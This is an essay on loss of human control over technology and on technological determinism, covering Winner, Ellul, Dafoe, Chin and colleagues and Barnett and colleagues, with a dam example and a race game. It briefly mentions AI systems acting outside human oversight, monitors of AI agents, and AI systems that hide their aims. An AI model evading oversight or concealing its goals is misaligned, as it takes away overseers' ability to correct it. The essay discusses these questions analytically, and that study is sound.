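# Loss of human control over technology and the debate on technological determinism

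## What it means to control a technology

Philosophers, historians, sociologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have debated whether societies can build technologies they cannot control and, if so, how much of the trouble comes from technology itself, from competition between firms and states, or from culture and choice. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Winner (1977) traced this worry from Thomas Carlyle in the early nineteenth century to Kurt Vonnegut in the twentieth. People who voice it often mean quite different things, and an invented example helps to keep these apart.

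A river authority runs a flood-warning system at a dam above a town. Gauges measure rainfall and the height of the river, and every ten minutes software estimates how likely the reservoir is to overflow within a day. When the estimate passes one threshold, a siren sounds in the town. At a higher threshold, motors open the dam's gates to let water out early, without waiting for anyone's approval, though an engineer on duty can cancel the opening. The town council licenses the system, and the national government decides which flood defences the country pays for.

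*Control in operation* is the ability to see what a running system is doing and to correct or stop it in time. Suppose the gates open forty seconds after the estimate crosses the threshold, and the engineer needs five minutes to find out whether a gauge is faulty. Her cancel button works, but the gates open before she can know whether to press it, so she has lost control in operation. But the council can still have the motors disconnected next week, and the government can still choose hand-operated gates for the next dam.

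*Control over use* is the ability of an institution or a society to restrict or withdraw a technology already in use. Suppose the engineer has her five minutes back and twenty years pass. The crews who used to work the gates by hand have retired, insurers cover only houses below automatic dams, and a new neighbourhood stands on the meadow that once flooded. The council votes to switch the system off, then finds that it would have to empty the neighbourhood first. Although the engineer still controls every opening, the town has lost the option of doing without the system.

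Control over use also requires more than the owner's willingness to hold back. Arnet (2026), in *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress*, distinguishes three protections against a powerful owner of technology: the power may not exist, outside restraints such as courts and regulators may limit it, or the owner may choose not to exercise it. A council that can only ask the dam's owner to hold back relies on the third protection, so it has very little control over how the dam is used.

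*Control over development* is a society's ability to decide which technologies people build, when, and in what form. Suppose manufacturers of dam gates compete on speed, and within a decade no model on the market has a cancel button. Our town can keep its old gates running, with the engineer in charge, or scrap them. But no parliament chose the new kind of gate, and none could have prevented it.

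An off switch may be a good answer to worries about how a technology operates without addressing worries about how it is used or developed.

### Four requirements

All three levels assume some idea of what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is any state of the world that someone wants. This definition excludes goals that are physically impossible, successes that come by luck, such as winning the lottery, and outcomes that would have happened anyway, such as a town avoiding floods during a drought. Whoever is in control can be a person, a company or a looser group such as a research community, and the same four requirements apply to all of them.

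The first part of control is the ability to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. For example, a river authority might keep a reservoir nearly full all summer for farmers. If the two councils that must agree on any new water level cannot do so when the autumn storms arrive, the gauges, software and gates will work perfectly but still hold the water at the summer level. Because nobody can revise this minor goal, the authority cannot achieve the major one of keeping the town dry.

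Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding, intervening, and sensing again to find out what the intervention did. If silt clogs the river gauge so that it shows a low river during a flood, the software will calculate correctly from a false reading and keep the gates shut. Chin and colleagues give a real case, Air France Flight 447, in which ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the aircraft was lost. Even with good readings, the deciding step needs an adequate model of the surroundings, one that includes the effects of the system's own actions.

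The next requirement comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose *law of requisite variety* (1956) holds that a system can keep things within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances it meets. Suppose an engineer has three gate settings to protect a town from twelve kinds of flood, and no setting gives the same result for two different kinds. Each setting can then keep the town dry in at most one kind of flood, so even the engineer's best choices can keep it dry in at most three of the twelve.

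The size of a controller's possible actions matters as well as their number. If the gates can pass at most 400 cubic metres of water a second and a long storm brings 600, the town floods even though nothing has malfunctioned. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with a heating system in a blizzard. They add that speed matters too, since a thermostat that read the temperature once a year would be useless however strong the heater. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice. If the gates could pass 600 cubic metres a second but a rule capped them at 400 to protect a campsite, the system would be capable of preventing the flood, but the town would still flood.

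The last element is alignment, which means that the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole well enough that pursuing one does not wreck the other. Suppose the authority hires a contractor to run the dam's turbines and pays him for the electricity. A full reservoir makes more electricity, so he keeps it full and reports generous safety margins. The contractor is in control because he sets a goal and reaches it, but the authority is not. Chin and colleagues make the same point with a delivery driver who steals the parcels. The driver is in control of his plan, while the company has lost control of its deliveries.

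The question "is this technology under control?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who has control, and of what. A 2019 essay, *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, contrasts two approaches to control. Engineers in the tradition of the mathematician Norbert Wiener ask how a designer can specify exactly what a machine should do. Later critics asked who the designer was and whose needs the machine met. A dam could pass the engineers' test by working as designed, even if the design sent its water through the poorer half of the valley.

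The four requirements overlap. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. One can call this a shortage of variety, because the seal could not cope with the cold, or misalignment, because the goal of launching often had come to work against the goal of launching safely. Chin and colleagues accept both descriptions, and which one is more useful depends on whether the aim is to redesign the seal or the launch schedule. Variety and alignment also conflict with each other. Stricter rules for the gate crew align their conduct with the authority's wishes but also take away responses they might need in a storm nobody planned for.

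In the last of the four failures at the dam, a man with a contract gained control. Nobody did in the other three, and no machine did in any of them. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without a machine gaining it, whereas in AI policy "loss of control" usually means an AI system operating outside human oversight. Disruption alone can be enough. Courts flooded with fabricated evidence, or journals flooded with fake papers, may become unable to do their work, even though the software that produced the fakes controls nothing.

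The reverse also holds. When the authority lets motors open the gates, the engineer gives up some control over each opening, but the town may gain more control over what it cares about, staying dry. Similarly, a shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. Automation is therefore not in itself a loss of control, but it becomes one if the goal people meant to keep turns out to have depended on the one they gave up.

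One objection to this broad definition is that nobody can control a social system from outside. Watson and Brezovec, social theorists whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only disturb such a system and that talk of control is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, which is the alternative these critics offer, is very close to what they call control. That seems right, so much of the disagreement is about words. A harder problem is that the definition leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context and lets people revise their goals. A town that gives up on staying dry and aims only to evacuate in time could count as being in control again. To use the definition honestly, one has to set the goal before asking whether anyone has lost control.

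### Technological and cultural determinism

Whether anybody could have stopped the gates without cancel buttons depends partly on what drives technical development in general. Technological determinism is a family of answers to that question, and it mixes the claim that technology develops by its own logic with the claim that technology shapes society more than society shapes it. The philosopher Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, makes nearly the same distinction, between the thesis that technical progress follows a single fixed track and the thesis that social institutions must adapt to the technological base. Winner reserves "technological determinism" for claims of the second kind. He divides its strongest form into two hypotheses: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns, and that technical change is the most important single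 source of social change. He uses *autonomous technology* for the belief that technology has escaped human control and follows its own course.

One can believe that invention follows a logic of its own without believing that technology shapes society, and vice versa. In antiquity, Hero of Alexandria developed a simple steam engine and a wheeled cart that ran on wooden rails. The engine remained a toy, and the cart carried gods onto the stage. As Winner tells the story, advanced technical knowledge existed for centuries with little effect on how people lived. The story does not show that invention follows its own logic, but it is consistent with that view, because inventions might come in a fixed order and still change nothing outside the workshop. It is at least as easy to believe that technology shapes society but that people choose the technology. A council might choose freely between a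 dam and a set of levees, for reasons of taste, money or local pride, and the choice might then determine for a century where people farm and where they build and insure their houses.

In *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990), the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three meanings of the term. In the *normative* sense, technology dominates society because people have let efficiency and productivity replace political and ethical standards. In the *unintended consequences* sense, people act on purpose, but what they build has effects they did not foresee and cannot manage. In the strict sense, which Bimber called *nomological*, the past and the laws of nature fix one course of technical development, whatever people value, and society has to adjust to it. Bimber thought that only this last sense should be called determinism. Allan Dafoe's later typology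 includes military and economic competition.

The normative and unintended-consequences senses are about control. A country that compares dams only by cost per cubic metre of water has stopped setting some of its own goals, though it could start again. A country whose dams unexpectedly empty its fisheries set its goals but failed to reach them. The nomological sense is about causes. If it is true, gates without cancel buttons were inevitable, and nobody can have lost control over development because nobody ever had it. Winner remarks that calling something "out of control" is interesting only if we expected it to be under control. A strict determinist has no grounds for that expectation, so strict determinism fits poorly with the complaint that technology has escaped us.

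*Cultural determinism* is the opposite claim, that culture and social relations determine which technologies arise and what they do. On this view, the valley got automatic gates because its people trust machines more than officials, or because the landowners downstream had enough votes to get them, and the same gates would have meant something else in another valley. Both determinisms come in degrees. The notes for UC San Diego's *CSE 175*, a course on the ethics of information technology, distinguish hard forms, in which one force is dominant and irresistible, from soft forms, in which it is one influence among many. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, by Paragas and Lin, goes further and treats technological and social determinism as a continuum. Soft versions of the two are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much each influence matters in a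 given case.

Belief in determinism can have effects even if determinism is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that makes this point. A council convinced that automatic gates are inevitable will not vote on them, and will then have no control over whether they are installed, even if nothing about the technology made them inevitable.

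### Systems that warn and watch

Systems that people build to gain control are a hard test of all these views. A *predictive safety system* estimates the chance of some harm and warns people or acts on the estimate; the dam does both. A *monitoring system* watches people, machines or other software for signs of danger or rule-breaking. The kinds that matter most for the debate are military warnings of missile attack, hospital alarms that flag patients at risk, forecasts of where crime will occur or who will commit it, software that flags suspected fraud, and monitors that check the actions of AI agents. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

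A system that only warns does the sensing and leaves people to decide and intervene, and they may be tired, hurried, or used to false alarms. A system that acts on its own estimate does all three without them. The time available to correct a mistake also varies widely. Officers who receive a false missile warning may have minutes to recognise that it is false, while a false accusation of fraud can stand for years before anyone with the power to withdraw it looks at the file.

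## The view that technology follows its own course

Several writers have argued that designers decide much less than they think. In their view, each invention depends on earlier ones, people adopt whatever works best, and what they adopt creates problems that only more technology can solve, so technical development has a direction even if nobody intended one. On this account, designers may have less control than they seem to over such things as how long an engineer has to cancel a gate opening or an officer has to recognise a false missile warning.

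### Hand mills and steam mills

The easiest part of this case to accept is that inventions come in a certain order. Karl Marx wrote that the hand mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam mill a society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner found two claims in this line, that the steam mill had to come after the hand mill and that each mill brings its own kind of society.

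Heilbroner largely accepted the first claim. Inventors can work only with the knowledge of their time and build only what its workshops can make. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but nobody could bore a full-sized cylinder accurately enough until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a new machine for the job in the mid-1770s. Heilbroner also pointed out that several people often made the same invention independently, and that no invention came far ahead of its time. In his view, a society might never reach the steam mill, but it could not get there without first developing earlier technology.

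He accepted the second claim with more reservations. One person can work a hand mill at home, but a steam mill needs a building, regular fuel deliveries, mechanics and other workers. The workers have to arrive at the same hour because one engine drives all the stones, so somebody has to supervise them. The machinery therefore limits how the work can be organised, but it does not determine who owns the mill, since the supervisor need not work for a capitalist, as Soviet factories showed.

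Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism applies to only one period of history. In a sentence that Winner quotes, he described it as a period when the forces of technical change had been released but the means of guiding them were "still rudimentary". If he was right, weak institutions explain much of a society's lack of control over technological development, and stronger ones might help it regain some control.

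### Ellul and the most efficient means

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul was gloomier, because he thought the institutions had come to work by the same logic as the machines. His subject in *The Technological Society* (1954) was *technique*, by which he meant all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient available. Assembly lines, police procedures and advertising campaigns all count as technique. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, warns that Ellul often writes as though technique had a will of its own, although he did not believe that it exists apart from what people and machines do.

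Ellul held that earlier societies had few methods, which were local, and made little effort to perfect them. People fitted their tools into a way of life that they valued for other reasons. In his account, this changed around 1800, when five conditions coincided, including a growing population and a suitable economy. He therefore did not think the technological society was inevitable, though he thought it kept itself going once it existed.

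In Ellul's account, technology follows its own course partly by turning choices into calculations. When engineers find that one of two pumps moves more water for the same fuel, they have nothing left to deliberate about, just as no one deliberates about whether four is greater than three. They seem to be choosing, but they only record the result. Ellul called this *automatism*.

Each method that people adopt in this way creates a need for others. Factory owners with more productive machines needed new commercial methods to keep the machines fully used. Making and consuming the extra goods drew people into cities. The cities needed planners, and mass entertainment to make life there tolerable. Each step solved a technical problem left by the previous one and created new problems. Because the methods depend on one another, Ellul denied that a society could keep the good ones and drop the bad.

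His example was nuclear energy, which he thought researchers could achieve only by developing the atomic bomb first. The history fits this poorly. Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test, and the plutonium for that test came from reactors. Power stations did come after the bomb, but governments at war had wanted the bomb first, which explains the order at least as well as any technical necessity.

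The last step is the loss of ends. People still talk about happiness, liberty and justice, but they treat the meaning of these words as settled and focus on finding better means. Eventually efficiency is the only standard that affects decisions, and moral objections to an efficient method seem irrelevant. Heystee concludes that people who fear a future AI escaping human control miss the fact that society as a whole already pursues an end that nobody chose.

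Efficiency is a ratio of output to input, so someone has to choose which output to count. The most efficient dam for making electricity would differ from the most efficient one for watering farms or for keeping a town dry, and measurement can't tell a council which purpose to choose. Ellul could answer that somebody made that choice long ago and everyone has since stopped noticing it, which is often true. But people can reopen a choice they have forgotten, so their forgetting it isn't enough to support Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous.

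Heystee's extension of the argument to AI has a similar gap. He suggests that Ellul would trace image recognition and language software to the need to process ever more data, and would discount curiosity and financial incentives. Large quantities of data create demand for such software, but they do not explain why investors paid for these programs and left other technical problems unsolved.

### Drift, imperatives and reverse adaptation

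Winner borrowed much from Ellul, but he broke the idea of autonomous technology into separate processes that can each be checked against cases. One of his cases comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. The herders saw that it would make the annual roundup much faster and gave up their skis and dogsleds.

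The Skolts had a good reason to choose the snowmobile, but they did not choose the changes that followed. They no longer spent the winter close to their animals, and the tame reindeer turned wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups put too much strain on pregnant females. The machines and their upkeep cost cash, so many families sold their stock and left herding. A community that had been highly egalitarian soon had clear winners and losers.

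Winner calls this pattern *technological drift*, in which many innovations interact and produce results that nobody planned and hardly any institutions exist to steer. He does not think drift is always innocent. For instance, anyone could have predicted that cities would grow louder and could have set limits before the noise damaged people's health. He argues that modern societies avoid asking about such harms in advance because they count on unforeseen benefits, and that they call the result progress.

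The *technological imperative* concerns what a technology requires before it can work. Heart transplants require donor hearts, which became a scarce resource only when surgeons learned to transplant them. Cars likewise require roads, fuel supplies and repair shops. These requirements are conditional, because people must have roads only if they want cars, and they need not want cars. Winner argues that people lose sight of this condition once their way of life depends on the technology. People who rely on electricity for cooking, heating and work no longer debate whether they want it, so every new power station seems necessary.

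*Reverse adaptation* goes further: people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. Winner's examples include American college entrance tests. Nobody had decided that writing mattered less, but machines could score only pencil marks in boxes, so the tests did not measure it. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would stop valuing writing. If control includes the ability to set goals, this is a worse loss than drift, because schools may reach their goals every year without noticing that the goals came from the scoring machine.

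He also describes the American space agency NASA after the moon landings, when it proposed a shuttle, voyages to the planets and colonies in space. The underlying argument for each project was that the country must not break up such a fine team. This second example is weaker than it looks, because an organisation that looks for a new purpose can still be refused one. NASA got its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell steeply from the mid-1960s and the government cancelled the last planned moon landings.

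Winner calls the idea that technology is autonomous bizarre on its face, but uses it as a clue to real troubles. Nobody, he says, claims that the car drives itself, only that the relation between car and driver is no longer the one we expect. He prefers "somnambulism", or sleepwalking, to determinism as a description of how societies deal with technology. The term allows that societies could wake up, but he also dismisses as "almost pure fantasy" the reassurance that people could take existing systems apart at any time and build something better.

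Winner proposed instead that groups agree to give up selected devices for a while and study which habits and needs become apparent. He called this *epistemological Luddism*, after the English textile workers who smashed machines, though he did not advocate destroying any. The proposal would be pointless if technology governed itself. He seems to have concluded that people have let control lapse, and that what they have built since makes it hard to recover.

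### The claim that the future of AI is already written

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published a much bolder version in October 2025. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people do not choose the order in which they discover technologies or control where technology is heading. It also argues that AI that fully replaces human labour is inevitable, and desirable because it would bring abundance and medical cures. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but never stop it.

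They have a business interest in this argument. The essay ends with an invitation to software engineers to work for the company, and engineers with doubts about replacing human labour may find it easier to join if they think it will happen anyway. That is a reason to read the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

Besides simultaneous invention, the main evidence Barnett and colleagues give is convergence between civilizations that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities laid out on a grid, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and their relatives, which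 evolved separately and both work like a camera.

The similarities are real, and shared problems are a good explanation for them. But the list is selective. The Spanish also had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. Perhaps both peoples were following the same course of development, but the Spanish were much further along, and that gap mattered more to the Aztecs than the shared course did. The example of eyes also weakens the argument. The nerve fibres of a vertebrate eye run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it, while an octopus has no blind spot. Two designs can converge on the same function and still differ in ways that matter to their users.

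In *Technocalvinism*, an essay named after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved, Drago uses the wheel as a counterexample to the convergence argument. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that different civilizations invented independently. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but did not use carts, even though the Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs.

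I think the lack of draft animals is a better explanation than he allows, since a handcart improves on a porter much less than an ox cart does.

But that explanation implies that an invention can be worth a great deal in one place and very little in another, so there is no single order for everyone to follow. Drago also cites a Greek machine from the second century BC that tracked the heavens. Nobody built anything similarly complex again until the fourteenth century AD at the earliest. This is awkward for Heilbroner too, because the machine looks like an invention far ahead of its time.

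Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have held some technologies back. They say nuclear power is easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams can replace it. They grant that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to bring benefits and has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This is much narrower than their opening claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever it chooses.

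Drago objects that nobody could test the claim. Barnett and colleagues can say that a technology's advantage was decisive if people adopt it, and that it was not decisive or that people need more time if they don't. The objection is fair because Barnett and colleagues give no way to recognise a decisive advantage before seeing what people do. They could make the claim testable by naming the technologies and dates in advance, and past cases of restraint offer a rough test.

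Renewable energy is Drago's best example of steering. Governments and investors paid for it while it could not compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. Barnett and colleagues could reply that they already allow for choice in fields with substitutes, such as energy. But renewable energy became a competitive substitute partly because people had paid to develop it, so people can change whether a technology is irreplaceable. Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, wants the same effort for AI that assists workers. He claims only that such AI may be able to compete with full automation, and he has not shown that it can.

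A modest form of determinism still holds. Inventors can take the next step only once certain things are in place, and then somebody often takes it soon. A large, immediate advantage is also hard to turn down when a rival might seize it, although that pressure comes more from competition than from any logic inside technology.

### From invention to control, and from control to blame

Even if somebody will certainly build AI that can do every job, people may still be able to control it. Autumn storms are also certain, and towns build dams for that reason. A flood dam mostly holds water back and releases it at a better time, which is enough to keep houses dry.

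Barnett and colleagues partly concede this when they write that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. People could then still control how a technology is used, when it is built and what form it takes. For example, automatic gates may have been inevitable, but it would take a separate argument to show that they had to be built without a cancel button.

Some evidence suggests that control over the use of a technology can fail. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not hold back Protestantism, and the United States government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. In both cases the authorities were trying to keep people from something they wanted and could copy cheaply, so these cases are weak evidence about technologies that need a few large, visible plants.

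The step from "nobody can control it" to "nobody is responsible" is even weaker. Drago accuses the founders of Mechanize of taking it, which is not quite fair, since they say that people can speed up automation and argue that they should. But anyone who accepts their premise and dislikes the result could still use this excuse. It fails because people are responsible for what they do even if someone else would have done it, just as a getaway driver is guilty even if the gang had another driver waiting. People can also be responsible for when a technology arrives. If full automation arrives twenty years early, some people lose twenty years of wages and others get cures twenty years sooner, and whoever brought it forward is responsible for both.

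Winner describes a harder problem, which is that everyone in a large organisation can have an excuse for the harm it does. At his trial in 1961 Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the trains that took millions of people to their deaths, called himself a small cog. Lieutenant William Calley's defence made a similar plea when he was tried for the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley was supposedly too close to the killing to be at fault, while his commanders said they were too far away to know about it.

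Winner finds Eichmann's excuse lame. He worries that large systems give almost everyone who works in them a similar excuse, and he doubts that teaching ethics to engineers will do much good if their employers then put them in positions where no one can act on what they learned. In such cases it may be very hard to say who did what, but people designed the chain of command that made it hard, and they can be asked why they designed it that way.

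## The view that competition forces adoption

Someone can doubt that technology has its own logic and still think that societies have little choice about adopting it, because a rival may adopt whatever they refuse. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind, built a theory on this competitive pressure in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he recalled an old saying that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything, and replied that military and economic competition forces people through it.

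### Dafoe's typology

Dafoe came to think that the label "technological determinism" covered several separate claims, although scholars in his department had told him when he began his doctorate that determinism was a straw man. He uses *technological politics* to mean the pursuit of political aims through design. For example, the straight boulevards of Paris helped cavalry reach riots. *Technological momentum* is the inertia of a system that people have already paid for, such as an American city laid out for cars. He also includes the unintended consequences that worried Winner, and claims about very long trends, such as the rise in transport speeds over centuries.

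These claims have different implications for control. The boulevards gave the authorities more control over Paris and the rioters less. The long trends are more troubling, because they continued under rulers with very different aims and nobody seems to have directed them.

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study particular workshops and meetings usually conclude that people control technology, while scholars who study changes over centuries usually conclude that they don't. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. He compares them to scientists who study waves. Some have shown that wind makes ripples and others that stones make splashes, and then a colleague reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss her finding just because they can't see the Moon pulling on the water, but she still needs to explain how it does so.

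Dafoe explains the long trends with *military-economic adaptationism*. Each society can use or ignore a new technology until one of them uses it to gain wealth or military strength. The others then have to copy that use or risk losing trade, territory or independence to that society. After repeated competition, most of the surviving societies are ones that adopted the technology, even if few people in them liked how it changed their lives. Taste and culture still shape many choices, but only within the limits that competition leaves.

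Dafoe takes one of his examples, British electricity, from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government. Dafoe says it moved towards a national grid when the Second World War made this arrangement too costly. That date is too late, since Parliament legislated for the grid in 1926 and much of it was running by the mid-1930s. Cost had evidently become a strong argument for the grid in peacetime, so the example fits the economic half of his theory better than the military half.

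Dafoe argues that because wars are rare, competition works mostly through anticipation, with governments trying to imagine a defeat before they suffer one. This makes the theory harder to test, because a minister who orders railways for fear of a neighbour may leave the same records as one who orders them out of national pride. Dafoe acknowledges the difficulty, and he looked for a society that had resisted the pressure openly and for a long time.

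### Japan after Perry

Dafoe's example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who came to power in 1603 after a century of civil war in which guns had mattered a great deal. The shoguns restricted foreign contact and brought gunmaking under central control. Dafoe says that they paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the country had lost the skill. This is an exaggeration, because some gunsmiths kept working and villagers used guns against wild boar. But Japan did stop keeping up with European weapons, and for about two hundred years it suffered no serious harm as a result.

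In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamers that could move against the wind. He demanded that Japan open itself to American ships and promised to return the next year with a larger force. He did, and the shogun's government signed a treaty in 1854. After fifteen years of struggle following Perry's arrival, the shogunate fell in 1868 to rivals who ruled in the emperor's name, a change known as the Meiji Restoration. The new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry, conscripted commoners into its army and abolished the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. Japan won a war against Russia in 1905.

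Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only as long as stronger powers left it alone. The sea made invasion expensive, which gave Japan time that a kingdom on the Asian mainland might not have had. On this reading, Japan did control which technologies it used, but only while its neighbours were weak or uninterested.

The case is less clear-cut than Dafoe suggests. In *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, Smith describes as mythology the familiar story that Perry opened an isolated and backward country. Dutch and Chinese merchants had traded at Nagasaki throughout the period, and Japanese officials knew that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. Some Japanese were already arguing for Western guns, and Perry's arrival strengthened their side of the argument. This supports Dafoe's point about anticipation, but it weakens the picture of a society that ignored competition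 until Perry arrived.

An earlier episode, the spread of guns, raises doubts about what competition selects. Guns developed in Europe over several centuries but reached Japan in a finished form in 1543. *Guns and Government* (2009) uses this difference as a rough experiment and concludes that stronger government, rather than the arrival of guns, drove the military revolutions. If so, competition favoured rulers who could organise guns, among other things. Dafoe can accept this because his theory is about whole ways of living, but it becomes harder to predict what kind of society will follow a new weapon.

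Japan also had considerable choice in how it responded to competition. The Meiji leaders needed a modern army and navy, but they chose German models for the army and British models for the navy. China faced the same foreign warships but changed much more slowly.

### Two centuries of adoption

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, over about two hundred years. They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated.

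Their explanation begins with domestic resistance. Most countries import most of their technology, and a new machine usually threatens somebody with influence, such as the owners of the machine it would replace. Governments can protect these people with tariffs, monopolies or safety standards that the new machine cannot meet. When foreign threats grow, falling behind becomes more dangerous for a government than offending these people. Stalin said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or go under.

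The study is good evidence that rivalry affects the pace of adoption. It has more than 90,000 observations, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests because all countries share one international system, and the distribution of power in it has changed substantially only a few times in two centuries. Other changes at those times could explain part of the pattern. The study's explanation also implies that governments have often been able to hold technology back, at least while they felt safe.

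If military pressure matters most, weapons should spread faster than other machines. According to *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, they have done so outside the West since at least 1850. Rulers often acquired sophisticated arms while the rest of the country was still at an early stage of development. This supports Dafoe on weapons but limits his claim about whole societies, since many rulers evidently bought modern weapons without building schools and factories. Some may also have wanted the weapons to use against their own subjects, which competition with other states wouldn't explain.

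### A race between two firms

Competition can push people into a choice that all of them regret. Suppose two firms make dam gates, and each has designed a faster gate with no cancel button. Each can either wait for engineers to test the design or rush it to market. If both wait, they earn 3 each. If both rush, accidents damage the industry and they earn 1 each. If one rushes alone, it takes the market and earns 4, while the other earns 0.

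| | Firm B waits | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Rushing *dominates* waiting for A, meaning it is the better move whatever B does. It earns A 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. The same holds for B, so both rush and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Dafoe describes as a commitment problem. Both firms know they would do better if both waited, but neither can commit itself to waiting.

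Now suppose a regulator fines any firm that rushes. If the fine is F and the regulator catches a rushing firm with probability q, rushing costs qF on average. If the rival waits, rushing now earns 4 − qF and waiting earns 3. If the rival rushes, rushing earns 1 − qF and waiting earns 0. In both cases, waiting is better when qF is greater than 1. A fine of 10 is enough if the regulator catches more than one offender in ten, while a fine of 2 is enough only if it catches more than half.

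This is why it matters whether others can detect a move. An inspector can see that a gate has no cancel button, but may never notice a software change that makes the button useless. States usually have no regulator above them, so the penalty has to come from the rival. Suppose the firms play the game every year, and each rushes forever once it has seen the other rush. A firm that breaks the bargain earns 4 this year and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction d of this year's, keeping the bargain is at least as profitable when 3/(1 − d) is at least 4 + d/(1 − d), or when d is at least one third. If the rival takes two years to notice, the firm that cheats earns 4 for two years and d has to be at least 0.58, so the slower the detection, the more the firms must value future income for the bargain to hold.

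The size of the advantage also matters. If a firm that rushed alone earned 9, the expected fine would have to exceed 6 before waiting dominated. If it earned only 2, rushing would not dominate even without a fine, and a firm that thought its rival more likely than not to wait would do better to wait too. A delayed advantage is worth less, because firms discount distant income and rivals have time to copy the design.

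Trust becomes harder with more players. Suppose each rival keeps the bargain with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, and a single cheat ruins it for everyone. With twenty rivals, the bargain holds only about 36 per cent of the time. A firm in that position would do better to rush, even in the version where rushing alone earns just 2.

Competition doesn't force a race when there are few players and they can see one another's moves, or when going first brings little advantage. Payoffs also depend partly on what players believe. Barnett and colleagues, who expect full automation to bring abundance, would deny that everyone loses if everyone rushes, and a player who agrees with them has no reason to want a penalty for rushing. The game also models each firm as a single calculating decision-maker, although some AI companies have paused parts of their work despite competitive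 pressure.

### What people can still steer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* holds that, if research and development do not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The main objection is that "eventually" has no date, so no delay, however long, could count against the conjecture. The conjecture also assumes that research continues, which a society that wants to refuse a technology would try to change. Bostrom concluded from the conjecture that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

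Dafoe agrees that the order of inventions matters, and gives the example of the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. But he thinks such steering is difficult, because a person has to find two feasible paths and foresee where each leads. Anyone who can reliably spot the next feasible invention could also make a fortune from it, so others are probably looking too.

Efforts to steer technology may also change less than they seem to. Researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers. The method also made the models much better products. Dafoe suggests that without them it might have arrived about two years later, because companies would have needed it anyway. He therefore wants safety researchers to look for problems that the market won't solve in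 time, such as AI systems that hide their aims.

Dafoe also thinks that people can influence which abilities AI systems acquire first, and he would like skill at cooperation to come early. He mentions that two rivals could jointly build an AI system, check that it favours neither of them, and let it make decisions for both. This would solve the commitment problem in the game, but he warns against counting on it. Dafoe's employer is in the race, so the view that others would build the technology anyway is convenient for him, but he published the theory years before he joined the company.

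### Selection among AI systems

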